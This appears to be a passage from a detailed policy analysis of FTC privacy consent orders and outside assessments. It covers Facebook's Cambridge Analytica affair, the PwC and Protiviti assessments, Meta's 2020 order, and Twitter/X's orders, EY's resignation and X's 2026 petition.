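An assessor could have found Kogan more directly by reading the incident files, but only in the third period, after Facebook had opened a file on him. The investors' lawsuit describes an internal investigation that involved more and more employees from late 2015. It alleges that Cambridge Analytica certified in January 2016 that it had deleted the data, and that Facebook learned by that June that this was false. An assessor who requested a list of the period's known violations by developers and opened the largest cases should have found this one. PwC could then have reported it in April 2017, eleven months before the scandal broke. The assessor might also have learned from the files whether Facebook punished similar violations equally, which became an issue in the 2019 case.

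The simplest way for PwC to learn of the breach would have been for Facebook to tell it. The public record does not show whether Facebook did, and CBS News and the *Los Angeles Times* both noted that the redacted report leaves the question open. *Facebook Must Turn Over Records on How Execs Handle Data Privacy* (Stempel, 2019) reports that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged to a Senate panel in 2018 that the company did not tell the FTC or the affected users when it discovered the breach. This makes it more plausible that PwC did not know either, but doesn't prove it. If Facebook did tell PwC, the clean opinion is much harder to defend.

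PwC could have learned of this without relying on Facebook, since *The Guardian* had published its story fourteen months before the assessment period ended. The assessor could have searched the news for reports of misused Facebook data and asked the company about each one. Newspapers had also reported Google's Safari problem before PwC finished its report in that case.

### The Irish regulator's own audit

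Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner had audited Facebook in a different way shortly before the FTC order took effect. Facebook's Dublin subsidiary was responsible for users outside the United States and Canada, which brought it under Irish law. According to the Commissioner's *Facebook Ireland Ltd* (2011), the audit ran from October to December 2011 and considered complaints from the campaign group Europe-versus-Facebook.

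The regulator conducted the audit itself. Deputy Commissioner Gary Davis led a team that spent part of the three months at Facebook's Dublin headquarters. In a news release reproduced by beSpacific (2011), Davis called it the most comprehensive audit his office had ever undertaken. The criteria came from Irish and EU data protection law. The regulator published its report and a separate technical analysis within days of finishing, whereas the public could read PwC's assessments only in redacted form.

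The Irish report treated apps as a matter of user choice. The first recommendation listed in Privacy Laws & Business' *Facebook audit completed* was to give users a way to make an informed choice about how Facebook used and shared their information, including with third-party apps. Out-Law News reported that Facebook agreed to work on this and to stop keeping identifiable records of users' ad clicks indefinitely. The regulator then checked Facebook's progress and, in a second report in September 2012, praised the company's response but set a deadline for unfinished items, such as better user education (IAPP, 2012).

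This audit was better designed in most respects. The verifier had no client to please, the criteria came from the law, and the public could see what Facebook had agreed to do. But its effect on apps was disappointing. The regulator had raised the subject at least two years before Kogan's harvest, yet Facebook kept giving apps friends' data by default until April 2015. This may be partly because the audit aimed to encourage best practice. Commissioner Billy Hawkes left whether Facebook had broken the law to be decided through the separate complaints, so the recommendation on apps depended on Facebook's cooperation.

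### How the affair became public

*The Guardian*'s December 2015 story had not led to an FTC investigation. The affair became a scandal on 17 March 2018, when the paper published a report by Carole Cadwalladr and Emma Graham-Harrison that 50 million profiles had been harvested, an estimate that later rose to 87 million. Facebook had announced the evening before that it was suspending Cambridge Analytica. The report and the announcement are both listed as exhibits in the investors' case at the US Supreme Court (2024). Slights, a Delaware judge who heard a related shareholder case, wrote that users first learned of the breach from the news.

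Former insiders supplied much of the information the assessments had lacked. Christopher Wylie, who had worked for Cambridge Analytica, described how it had obtained and used the data. Sandy Parakilas, who had been responsible for policing outside developers at Facebook in 2011 and 2012, told *The Guardian* that the company had little idea what developers did with data once it left Facebook's servers. PwC's method included interviewing employees, so an assessor might have learned this years earlier by asking the people then doing Parakilas's job what happened to the data.

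The FTC announced its investigation on 26 March, nine days after the story. Terrell McSweeny, then a commissioner, told the *Daily Herald* that it was "a struggle to make sure third party assessments are truly independent". William Kovacic, a former commissioner, said of the wider system, "we've been trying to do it on the cheap".

### The 2019 complaint and the $5 billion penalty

The Justice Department filed its fifty-page complaint against Facebook on the FTC's behalf on 24 July 2019. The complaint does not name Cambridge Analytica. It concerns what Facebook had told users and how it had run its platform. The FTC dealt with the data harvest in separate actions, announced the same day, against Cambridge Analytica, its former chief executive Alexander Nix, and Kogan (FTC, 2019).

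Three of the six counts concerned friends' data. Facebook's privacy settings still did not tell users that friends' apps could read their posts, the practice the FTC had objected to in 2012. Facebook announced in April 2014 that the sharing would stop, but let existing apps continue for a year. After that it privately let more than two dozen developers continue, some until June 2018. Two other counts alleged that Facebook had misled users about facial recognition and had used phone numbers given for account security to target ads.

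The remaining count is the most relevant to the assessments, because it alleged that the privacy programme itself was unreasonable. Facebook did not screen developers in advance, so the programme depended on punishing those who broke the rules. According to the Justice Department, Facebook considered how much money a developer brought in when deciding the punishment. In 2013 Facebook considered cutting off data to apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising, while asking bigger spenders only to confirm that they needed the data. The department alleged that Facebook never told PwC about this unequal treatment, and none of the assessments mentioned it.

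Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting or denying the allegations. The previous record for an FTC civil penalty was $168 million. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019) explains how the government arrived at the range it sought. The government counted about 900 million views of Facebook pages with allegedly deceptive statements and treated each as a violation. The penalty came to roughly $5.56 a view, or about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue in total.

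This calculation depended on false statements to users, as the Safari penalty had. The government charged Facebook with misrepresenting how much control users had and how much access third parties had, but it brought no charge under the clause about the steps Facebook took to verify third parties' protections. The majority's 2012 assurance that Facebook would answer for the conduct of apps therefore remained untested. The settlement also replaced the 2012 order with a stricter one.

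### The defence of PwC

PwC declined to comment on its work, but it has a reasonable defence. An attestation covers only the assertion under examination, and Facebook wrote that assertion. PwC had stated that it was not checking Facebook's compliance with privacy laws in general. It offered "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee that no developer would cheat. The control it tested required developers to accept Facebook's rules, and Kogan had accepted the rules he broke. If the government's account is right, Facebook also withheld the fact that would have most undermined its claim to enforce those rules.

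The Justice Department named only Facebook as a defendant. However, shareholders alleged in Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Consolidated Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2018) that the assessor, PwC, had improperly certified the programme in its reports from 2013 to 2017.

The defence is stronger for Kogan's harvest than for the weakness that made it possible. The order, as well as Facebook's assertion, determined what PwC had to assess. It required each assessment to explain why the controls suited the company's size and the sensitivity of its data, and how they met the order's requirements. One of those requirements was to address foreseeable risks, and the FTC's 2012 complaint had listed friends' apps first. Facebook had more than 36 million outside apps on its platform that year. Even after testing every control on Facebook's list, PwC could have reported that asking developers to tick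 a box was too little for a platform of that size.

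## Meta under the 2020 order: a stricter assessment

Before Facebook settled in 2019, a court ruling had given the FTC a reason to change its orders. LabMD, a medical laboratory in Atlanta, had exposed a file with about 9,300 patients' details through file-sharing software on an employee's computer. The company refused to settle, and in 2016 the FTC ordered it to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, which was much the same wording as in the consent orders. In June 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the LabMD order as too vague to enforce.

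The judges considered what would happen if the FTC accused LabMD of breaking the order. An expert for the FTC would say that a reasonable programme needed some particular safeguard. LabMD's expert would disagree, and nothing in the order would help a judge choose between them. A judge who sided with the FTC anyway would be adding a term to the order after the company had supposedly broken it. Gray's paper, published the same year, had shown that assessors dealt with similar vagueness by testing whatever the company had put on its list.

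In January 2020 Andrew Smith, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, announced three changes to the agency's data security orders, citing seven orders from 2019 as examples. Orders would name specific safeguards, such as encryption and yearly staff training. Assessors would have to identify the evidence for their conclusions and keep it for the FTC. The FTC could refuse to approve a poor assessor for the next two-year period. Boards would receive the written programme, and senior executives would have to certify compliance every year.

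### The terms of the new order

Facebook agreed to stricter versions of these terms in July 2019. A federal judge approved the settlement on 23 April 2020, and four days later the FTC issued the same terms in its own *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020).

The new order drops the words "reasonably designed" and requires a programme that "protects the privacy, confidentiality, and Integrity" of users' information. It also lists what the programme must contain at a minimum, and several items respond directly to the Cambridge Analytica affair. Outside developers must certify each year what they use each type of data for, and Facebook must cut off those who don't. Facebook must also check on developers through manual reviews, automated scans and yearly tests. When it punishes a developer, Facebook may consider only the violation, the developer's malice or past record, and the law,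 so it can no longer take advertising revenue into account.

Facebook must tell both the assessor and the FTC within thirty days of confirming that a developer has probably misused the data of 500 or more users. A rule like this in 2015 would have required Facebook to report Kogan's harvest to PwC.

Facebook must also review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before releasing it. For riskier products, it must record which known safeguards it decided against and why. The assessor receives these documents every quarter, so it can see the controls Facebook rejected as well as those it adopted.

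The clauses on the assessment differ most from the earlier orders. No finding may "rely primarily on assertions or attestations" by management. The assessor must identify "any gaps or weaknesses", list the documents, samples and interviews it used, and explain why that evidence is sufficient. Facebook must disclose "all material facts" to the assessor. The assessor must keep its papers for five years and give them to the FTC within ten days of a request. It can't withhold them by citing trade secrets or legal privilege, although Facebook can still keep privileged material from the assessor.

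Facebook still chooses and hires the assessor. An FTC official and a committee of independent directors must approve the choice, and the court order published by the FTC (2019) gives the Justice Department the same right of approval. The FTC approves a firm for only one assessment at a time, so it can keep that firm from doing the next one. But the order gives the agency no express power to dismiss an assessor partway through. Facebook can do that only if most of the committee agrees.

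The committee must meet the assessor at least every quarter, partly without management present. Shareholders need two-thirds of the votes to remove a director for good-faith work on the committee.

Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must certify compliance every quarter and every year. These certifications are signed but not sworn, although the order requires some of the company's other compliance reports to be made under penalty of perjury. Zuckerberg may rely "solely" on his personal knowledge, certifications from his staff, and specified internal documents. The assessor's report is not among these sources, so a chief executive whose staff told him nothing could sign in good faith.

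### How much of Gray's advice the FTC took

Gray had proposed that assessors report directly to the FTC, that their reports be public, and that companies receive credit for reporting their own violations. The FTC largely accepted her objection to assessments based on management's assertions. It now demands specific evidence, which should make it harder for an assessor to present an interview as a test.

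The 2020 order partly strengthened reporting. Facebook must now send the FTC every assessment within ten days of completion, not only the first. But the report still comes from Facebook, and the assessor's regular meetings are with Facebook's board. The order also doesn't require Facebook to get the assessment's scope approved in advance, as Upromise had to after 2017. This matters less because the assessor must judge every part of the required programme, including WhatsApp's, whereas PwC had been able to leave out affiliates that Facebook ran independently.

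The FTC did not adopt Gray's other two proposals. The order neither requires publication of the assessments nor gives the company credit for reporting itself. It also does not require the data-flow map that she considered central to a privacy audit. According to the response Meta (2024) filed, the FTC returned to some of these gaps in 2023, when it proposed a "comprehensive data map" and duties to publish.

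### What Protiviti reported

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, chose Protiviti, a consulting firm owned by the staffing company Robert Half, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Protiviti's first assessment covered six months, from 25 October 2020 to 22 April 2021, and Meta sent it to the FTC on 1 July.

Protiviti found that the "key foundational elements" of an effective programme were in place but that some were more complete than others. The programme's gaps and weaknesses showed that "substantial additional work is required and additional investments must be made". These quotations come from the FTC's May 2023 *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*. An order to show cause is a formal notice that the FTC intends to change an existing order unless the company persuades it not to. The FTC said it had reason to believe that Meta had failed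 to establish an effective privacy programme. It relied heavily on Protiviti's findings and was also worried by the "sheer number" of gaps.

The public can't see that number because the FTC blacked it out, along with the number of areas into which Meta had divided its programme and nearly every individual finding. The headings are still legible and show that Protiviti found problems in most of the main areas, including risk assessment, product reviews, outside developers, data deletion and staff training. In one of the few complete sentences on the findings, the FTC describes the problems with outside developers as particularly significant because they had led to its previous case. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023) concluded that it was unclear which gaps the assessor had identified.

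Meta's response gives a little more detail, although Meta disputes some of the findings and parts of them remain redacted. The findings seem to have included slow investigation of possible incidents, unfinished staff training and too little monitoring of higher-risk developers.

The FTC made two other allegations, both about false statements to users, and described them almost in full. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook announced that an app would stop receiving a person's data if the person had not used it for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving it until June 2020. The other allegation concerned Messenger Kids, a messaging service for children under 13. Facebook had promised that children could talk only to contacts their parents had approved, but coding errors in 2018 and 2019 let some children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved.

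### Meta's reply

Meta discovered and disclosed these errors itself. It told the FTC about Messenger Kids on 15 July 2019, before the government filed the complaint that led to the $5 billion penalty, and it notified the parents. By its count, the errors affected fewer than 10,000 known users, about 0.5% of the total. It says it fixed each error within a day of finding it. It also reported the 90-day error in 2020. FTC staff investigated both matters and last wrote to Meta about them in March 2022, so it had some reason to think the agency had lost interest.

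The FTC was entitled to act on what Meta disclosed, since a false promise about who can talk to children is serious even if a bug caused it. But the outcome supports Gray's case for giving companies credit. Meta reported two errors that outsiders might never have found, and several years later the FTC cited both as reasons for a harsher order, which could make other companies less willing to report their own errors.

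Meta mainly argues that a gap in its privacy programme is not a breach of the order. The order requires the assessor to look for gaps and management to present the board committee with plans for fixing them. A programme of this size, only six months old, was bound to have some. Meta commissioned two experts who agreed: Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, and Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general who had monitored Volkswagen's compliance for the Justice Department. Both thought it would be more worrying if an assessor found no gaps.

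Meta adds that Protiviti judged it by a higher standard than the order's. Protiviti's criteria combined best practice from standard-setting organisations with its own professional experience, and the firm recorded even opportunities for improvement. Meta says many findings concerned procedures it had adopted voluntarily. For example, the order required training for employees, but Meta had extended it to interns and contingent workers. Other findings concerned only how Meta documented its safeguards. Protiviti also called the programme "appropriately comprehensive".

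Meta says the findings were out of date by 2023 because it had addressed them all, and that Protiviti's next report found no gaps in the great majority of safeguards. It complains that the FTC issued its order hours before Protiviti was due to give staff a preview of that report. It also points out that the FTC has not linked any of the gaps to actual harm to users.

FTC staff (2024) answered that general principles of compliance do not excuse Meta for failing to establish an effective programme in time. The order set a deadline of 180 days, so the fact that Meta was still improving its programme is a weak defence. Meta's strongest point is that the order never defines how serious or numerous gaps must be before they become a violation. By listing the safeguards it wanted, the FTC fixed much of the vagueness that had made the LabMD order unenforceable, but it did not write an equally clear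 rule for what should happen when an assessor finds a safeguard only partly working. Outsiders who haven't seen the findings can't tell whether Meta's gaps were partly working safeguards or missing paperwork.

### PwC and Protiviti compared

The change from three clean reports by PwC to a long list of gaps found by Protiviti is the best evidence that the new assessment clauses worked. The programme's newness alone doesn't explain the change, because PwC's first report also covered the first 180 days of a new programme.

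But the two firms had different tasks. PwC gave an overall opinion on whether management's controls provided reasonable assurance, and a firm can give a clean opinion while knowing of many small faults. Protiviti had to list every gap and used broader criteria. If PwC had followed the 2020 instructions in 2013, it would probably have listed gaps too. Part of the difference therefore comes from the change in what an assessor must report. That change is itself an improvement, because the FTC can ask about a weakness only if it knows of it.

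The new clauses were not the only change. Meta also had a new assessor, a $5 billion penalty that gave it reason to cooperate, and a programme it had redesigned "from the ground up", with far more in it to test. Protiviti also knew that the reputation of the previous assessments had suffered. Since all the new clauses took effect together, nobody can measure what each one contributed. The duty to list gaps and the limit on relying on management probably mattered most to the report, because they control what goes into it. The executives' certifications almost certainly did not affect it, because Meta did not have to submit any until after the order's first anniversary, when the six months Protiviti assessed had already ended.

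The comparison also doesn't show whether the new design catches broken promises. Meta itself disclosed the problems behind the two that the FTC alleged, and both problems had ended before Protiviti's assessment period began, so they aren't evidence for or against the firm. The better results in 2023 are also hard to interpret without the full reports, because Meta may have fixed its programme or Protiviti may have become more lenient after two years with a large client. Twitter has been under a similar order since 2022, which provides a second company to examine.

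### No new products without the assessor's approval

By Meta's count, the FTC proposed more than 800 changes to the order. One would bar Meta from profiting from data about users under 18, even after they become adults. Yuan and Swift (2026) reported in *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening* that this ban could stop Meta from training AI on minors' data. Another change would expand Meta's duty to report misuse to explicitly cover the company's violations of its own commitments.

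The most important change for the assessor was that Meta could not release any new or modified product, service or feature until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied with the order and had no material gaps or weaknesses.

This would have given an assessment an immediate consequence for the first time. The FTC took 22 months to act on Protiviti's report. A company that can't release products until it fixes a control will fix it sooner. EPIC supported tougher terms, arguing that the record fine and the 2020 restrictions had not worked.

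Meta objected that the ban was vague and too broad. It said that most of its product changes have nothing to do with privacy, yet a single material gap anywhere in the programme would block all of them. It also argued that the ban had no connection to the alleged violations, since it had already dealt with the assessor's findings. Thompson, its expert, warned that other companies will refuse independent reviews if regulators treat them as grounds for punishment.

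The bar could also have damaged the assessments. Protiviti would have held a veto over every release by the company that hired it. Calling a gap "material" could have cost its client a great deal of money, so Protiviti would have been under pressure to choose a milder word. The FTC's power to approve assessors would offset some of that pressure, but only if the agency could recognise a lenient report. A narrower rule that blocked only products that depend on the faulty control would keep most of the incentive to fix the problem and put less pressure on the assessor.

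### Which body controls the order

None of these arguments has been resolved, because Meta and the government have spent more than three years disputing who may decide them. The dispute arose from their 2020 settlement, whose terms appeared both as an attachment to a court order and as an FTC order.

The FTC relied on a law that lets it modify its orders when circumstances have changed or the public interest requires it. Meta replied that the agency had never used this power to add major duties to a consent order without the company's agreement. Meta's 2012 agreement had expressly allowed later changes, but the 2020 settlement contained no such general clause. Meta also argued that only the court could change terms that the court had approved. It had paid $5 billion partly to settle the matter, and it argued that no company would do that if the FTC could change the terms afterwards.

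In November 2023 Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the settlement, rejected Meta's request to stop the FTC. He held that he had ordered Meta to consent to the new FTC order but had not ordered it to obey the terms, so he had no jurisdiction over the agency's proceeding. Meta filed a separate constitutional challenge two days later. Another judge and the appeals court both refused to halt the proceeding on those grounds, according to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025). In that decision the FTC concluded that it could modify consent orders, subject to Meta's appeal against Kelly's ruling.

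Meta won the appeal in May 2025, when the D.C. Circuit held in *United States v. Facebook, Inc* (2025) that Kelly had jurisdiction over the privacy terms. The court acknowledged that the documents themselves were unclear and relied mainly on Kelly's 2020 opinion, which had described the terms as part of what he was ordering. It did not decide whether the FTC could also modify the terms or whether Meta had broken them, and it sent the case back to Kelly.

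Meta asked again for an injunction, according to MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*. The government opposed the request in April 2026. It argued, in a filing quoted in MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026), that Meta had negotiated the settlement knowing that the law let the FTC modify its own order, subject to review by an appeals court. Meta's lawyer argued at a hearing that the D.C. federal court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. Protiviti's first report is more than five years old.

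## Twitter and X: fifteen years under FTC orders

Twitter came under its first FTC order in March 2011, seven months before Google's became final. Hackers had broken into its internal systems in 2009, in one case by using a program to guess an administrator's password, a common dictionary word. The FTC charged Twitter with falsely claiming that it protected users' nonpublic information and honoured their privacy choices. The order prohibited further false claims of this kind and required a comprehensive security programme, with an outside assessment every two years.

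### Phone numbers given for security

From May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter collected phone numbers and email addresses to secure users' accounts, for example by sending login codes, and also used them for advertising. Advertisers could upload lists of their customers' contact details, and Twitter showed their ads to users whose details matched. The FTC said this affected more than 140 million users. X Corp., as Twitter is now called, said in its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) that it used the details only internally and never gave them to advertisers.

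The practice lasted long enough for three biennial assessments, but the assessors had little reason to notice it because the 2011 order required them to assess only the security programme. A security assessor checks whether hackers or unauthorised employees can get at the phone numbers. Twitter's advertising system had permission to access them, so an assessor could have correctly reported strong passwords and well-kept access lists while that system used the numbers for a purpose Twitter had not mentioned when it asked for them.

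The broken promise fell under a different clause, the ban on false statements, which no assessor had to check. To find the breach, someone would have had to compare what Twitter told users when it asked for their phone numbers with a list of the systems that later read those numbers. OpenAI's SOC 2 audit similarly does not check whether the company keeps its promise not to train on business customers' data.

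Twitter itself disclosed the practice in a public post on 8 October 2019. The government had accused Facebook of the same practice that July, less than two months before Twitter stopped. The Facebook case may have prompted Twitter to check its own systems.

### The 2022 settlement

The Justice Department sued Twitter on the FTC's behalf in May 2022, and Twitter settled at once for $150 million without admitting or denying the allegations. As in the Safari and Facebook cases, the government alleged that the company had made false statements. It did not accuse Twitter of running a poor security programme.

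The FTC then replaced the 2011 order with one that runs until at least 2042. It modelled the new assessment rules on Facebook's stricter 2020 order. Other terms respond to the misuse of phone numbers. Twitter must assess the risks before it uses personal data in a new way. If the risks are material, it must write a review that records the context in which it collected the data, what it told users and what limits follow from that. The order's example of a context is information given "under security settings". A senior officer, or a team of no more than five people, must take responsibility for each decision to use the data.

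These terms could also apply to AI training. If the company wanted to train a model on private messages, or give another company access to them for that purpose, it would first have to assess the risks. The order does not protect information that users intend to make public, so it puts few limits on training on public posts.

Twitter must also keep a copy of every widely circulated statement it makes about privacy and security. This is close to the inventory of promises that Gray found missing from the Google and Facebook assessments. But the assessor still examines only the programme, and the order does not require the assessor to compare the statements with what the company does. The reporting rule is also weaker than Facebook's, because Twitter must send only the first assessment to the FTC and keeps later ones until the agency asks for them.

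The FTC also gained the power to ask questions itself. The company must answer written demands within fourteen days, under penalty of perjury, and the agency can question witnesses under oath without first going to court.

### Zatko's allegations

In July 2022 Peiter Zatko, a well-known security researcher, sent a complaint about Twitter to the FTC, the SEC and the Justice Department. *The Washington Post* and CNN published it the next month. Zatko had run Twitter's security from late 2020 until the company dismissed him in January 2022. He alleged that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order and had misled the FTC about it. He also said that about half of the company's employees had access to the live systems that held users' data. Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, called the complaint a false narrative, and the company said it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance.

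If Zatko was right, his allegations discredit the assessments more than the misuse of phone numbers does, because giving half the staff access to user data is a security failure and the assessors had been hired to examine security. They could have measured it by comparing the accounts that had access with the jobs that needed it. Zatko told a Senate committee that September that the FTC was letting companies grade their own homework.

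### The change of owner

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022, less than four weeks before the order's deadline for the new privacy and security programme. Twitter laid off about half its workforce on 4 November. Within a week, the chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, the chief information security officer, Lea Kissner, and the chief compliance officer, Marianne Fogarty, resigned. They were the last three members of the committee that was supposed to keep the company's data practices in line with the order.

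The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023) quotes former employees' sworn testimony about the following weeks. Kissner said that about half of the security programme's controls no longer had anyone responsible for them. Kieran put the figure for privacy controls at about 37%. Kissner also testified that cost-cutting had hampered work on technical limits to stop the company from using contact details for the wrong purpose, the failure that had just cost it $150 million.

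Kieran said the company launched Twitter Blue, a paid verification service, so quickly that it did not follow its usual security and privacy review. It suspended the service a day later, after reports of fake accounts. The launch came shortly before the programme's deadline, so it may not have broken the order. In December, Musk reportedly told staff to give an outside journalist full access to Twitter's systems. Security employees intervened, and the journalist worked through staff instead. That month, employees also moved servers to another data centre without wiping them first, which was against company policy.

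The government chose these passages to support its case, and some of the witnesses had left on bad terms. But a company can count the controls that have no owner, and the outside assessor noticed similar gaps in information the company supplied in December and January.

The FTC learned much of this by using its new powers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order*, the agency sent three demand letters in the five months before the takeover. It then sent 17 more, containing over 200 demands, and questioned five former employees. The first assessment was not due until July 2023, so the FTC learned about the company sooner by asking directly than it could have from an assessor.

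### EY resigns

In July 2022, Twitter hired EY, which had also assessed Google. EY expected to begin work at the company's offices in January 2023, but in December Twitter said it did not have the staff to help. EY asked again at least once a week. Its main contact at the company changed six times in two months. In February, Twitter offered a start date of 15 March, about ten weeks before the assessment period ended. EY resigned on 27 February.

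David Roque, an EY partner, testified that the firm doubted it could test every control in the time left and wondered whether any executive could sign the usual letter confirming that the company had described its programme truthfully. The 2022 order forbids an assessor from relying primarily on management's statements, but EY still needed someone in management who understood the programme. EY resigned without producing a report, but its resignation was a clearer warning than a report based on whatever evidence it could have gathered in ten weeks.

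Roque also described pressure from the FTC, whose staff met EY in December 2022 and January 2023. At the second meeting, they listed procedures they expected the firm to carry out. They also said they would be surprised if the report found no problems in certain areas, and would want to know why. Roque felt the agency was "trying to influence the outcome of the engagement before it had started".

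X accused the FTC of bullying EY and of witness tampering. The government replied that FTC staff had asked about weaknesses they already knew of, and that nothing in the order stopped them from talking to the assessor. It pointed out that Roque had little experience with regulators and had not cited the meetings as a reason for resigning. He had also worried that X would be upset by an unfavourable report.

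FTC staff were right to tell EY what to test. Gray had wanted assessors to answer to the agency, and in the Upromise case the FTC had insisted on approving the scope in advance. The staff also had good reason to expect gaps, since a clean report on a programme with so many controls that no one owned would have been hard to believe. But because they told EY what results to expect, X could have blamed the FTC for any gaps EY then reported. The agency could have avoided much of this risk by sending its list of tests to EY and the company in writing and leaving the conclusions to EY.

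### The court's refusal and FTI's assessments

In July 2023 X asked a federal court in California to end or change the settlement and to stop the FTC from questioning Musk. Judge Thomas Hixson refused that November. He held that the court had ordered Twitter to consent to a new FTC order, but that the FTC order was not itself a court order. He wrote that the FTC order would still bind X even if he "completely vaporized" the court's part of the settlement, so he did not need to decide whether the FTC had put improper pressure on EY.

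Judge Kelly interpreted Meta's settlement in much the same way that month. The D.C. Circuit later overruled him, but its decisions do not bind courts in California. X had to ask the FTC to release it from its order.

By then X had a new assessor, FTI Consulting, which the FTC had approved. FTI has completed two assessments. X says the second, which covers May 2023 to May 2025, found no material noncompliance and concluded that the company had "implemented and maintained" the required programme. FTI reviewed documents, interviewed staff, took samples and tested controls.

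This is better evidence than PwC's reports on Facebook, because FTI worked under stricter rules. It is also plausible that X, which was in chaos in 2022, had rebuilt its programme by 2025. But the public has seen only the passages of FTI's findings that X chose to quote, because X asked the FTC to keep the supporting exhibit confidential. The order requires the assessor to report "gaps or weaknesses" as well as material noncompliance, but the public version of X's petition does not say whether FTI found any. It also does not quote findings from the first assessment, which covered the year of the takeover.

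### X's petition to end the order

X filed its petition on 15 May 2026. It asked the FTC to set the order aside, or at least end it by 31 December 2026, before preparations begin for another assessment. That assessment would cover the first full two-year period since Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X in March 2025.

X says the order has cost it nearly $17 million since 2022. Of this, $15.6 million went to lawyers and auditors, and the rest is the estimated value of 13,000 hours of staff time. X also says it produced more than 22,000 documents. The figures it gave the court in 2023 show more than 200 individual demands contained in 17 letters, though in one passage X claims to have answered more than 200 demand letters.

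X first argues that Twitter no longer exists, because the company has a new owner, name and management, and everyone responsible for the misuse of phone numbers has left. It cites a 1995 decision in which the FTC set aside old orders against the publisher that became DC Comics. Senators Edward Markey, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden reply, in a letter published by Markey's office (2026), that X kept Twitter's users and their data, and that the order expressly binds Twitter's "successors and assigns". Musk also signed the purchase agreement a month before the 2022 order but completed the deal five months after it. The staff who left included the people in charge of complying with the order, so their departure is a doubtful argument for less oversight.

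Second, X argues that the order has served its purpose and now duplicates other privacy laws. The company also says that a California appeals court has disproved the FTC's case. In January 2026 that court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by Twitter users, finding that the privacy policy disclosed the use of contact details for marketing. The state's supreme court has since agreed to review the case, on what X says is a narrow question about who may sue.

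The FTC's case, however, was about what Twitter told people when it asked for a phone number. A general statement in a privacy policy does not necessarily correct a misleading request, just as Upromise could not rely on an explanation two screens down. X also argues, awkwardly, that the policy plainly allowed the practice, while describing the practice as an unintended engineering failure that Twitter promptly fixed.

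The third argument concerns free speech. In December 2022 Musk was letting journalists examine Twitter's internal messages for reports known as the Twitter Files. The FTC demanded the names of all journalists with access to internal material and asked why the company had given them access. X calls this an attempt to intimidate the company over its views. The senators answer that the order regulates privacy and does not affect what X may publish. The former employees' testimony gave the FTC a good reason to ask which systems the journalists could reach. Its question about why the company gave them access is harder to defend, and X is right that a broad power to demand documents from a publisher can be abused.

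Finally, X argues that ending the order would help the United States lead in AI, because the order takes engineers away from AI work. X belongs to the same group as xAI, which develops the Grok models. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

X's own figures make this argument look weak. Its 13,000 hours over four years come to about 3,250 a year, or less than two full-time jobs, and X does not say that engineers did all the work. The senators also see xAI's record as a reason for more oversight, because Grok had generated sexualised images of women and children without consent.

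### Support and opposition

EPIC (2026) and 14 other groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, urged the FTC to keep the order for its full term. The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) warned that ending it would look like another "politically motivated pardon" for people connected to the Trump administration. Musk was one of the largest donors to Trump's 2024 campaign.

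Twelve states led by Iowa supported X, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). Others focused more on the length of FTC orders than on X. Villafranco's *Rethinking FTC Order Duration* (2026) presents his law firm's comment, which questions the agency's practice of making orders last twenty years. Szóka and Jung (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, wrote for a technology policy think tank that X's order probably needs revision and perhaps should end. But they wanted the FTC to make general rules first, arguing that freeing companies one at a time would let it reward its favourites.

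That seems the best of the proposals. Twenty years is a long time in this industry, and a rule could let any company apply for early release after, say, several good assessments that the public can read. X would have a stronger case under such a rule if it published FTI's reports.

The FTC (2026) took comments until 2 July and said the commissioners would then vote. The petition was still pending when the senators wrote on 22 July, and the FTC does not appear to have announced a decision since.

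### An agency that can withdraw its own orders

The law that let the FTC propose harsher terms for Meta also lets it drop an order altogether, as it did in December 2025 for the AI company Rytr. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce customer reviews, and a 2024 order had banned that feature because the FTC thought people would use it to write fake ones. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* recounts that the two sitting commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, set the order aside without waiting for a petition. In the previous 25 years the agency had reopened an order on its own initiative only a handful of times, nearly always to modify it.

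The commissioners decided that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law and that the order burdened AI innovation. Ferguson had voted against the order in 2024. Their decision is defensible, because the order banned a tool with lawful uses and the complaint offered little evidence that it had harmed anyone. X cites the decision as a precedent, but only the point about innovation applies to X's case. The complaint against Twitter described an ordinary deception, and all four commissioners at the time approved the settlement, including two Republicans who called it "excellent".

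The FTC had also set aside an order in a merger case involving Exxon, after concluding that the underlying complaint was deficient. These decisions show that a twenty-year order lasts only as long as a majority of commissioners wants it to, which makes the agency's membership more important. A 1914 law lets a president remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and in 1935 the Supreme Court held that a president could not remove one merely over policy. President Trump nevertheless dismissed the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, challenged her removal.

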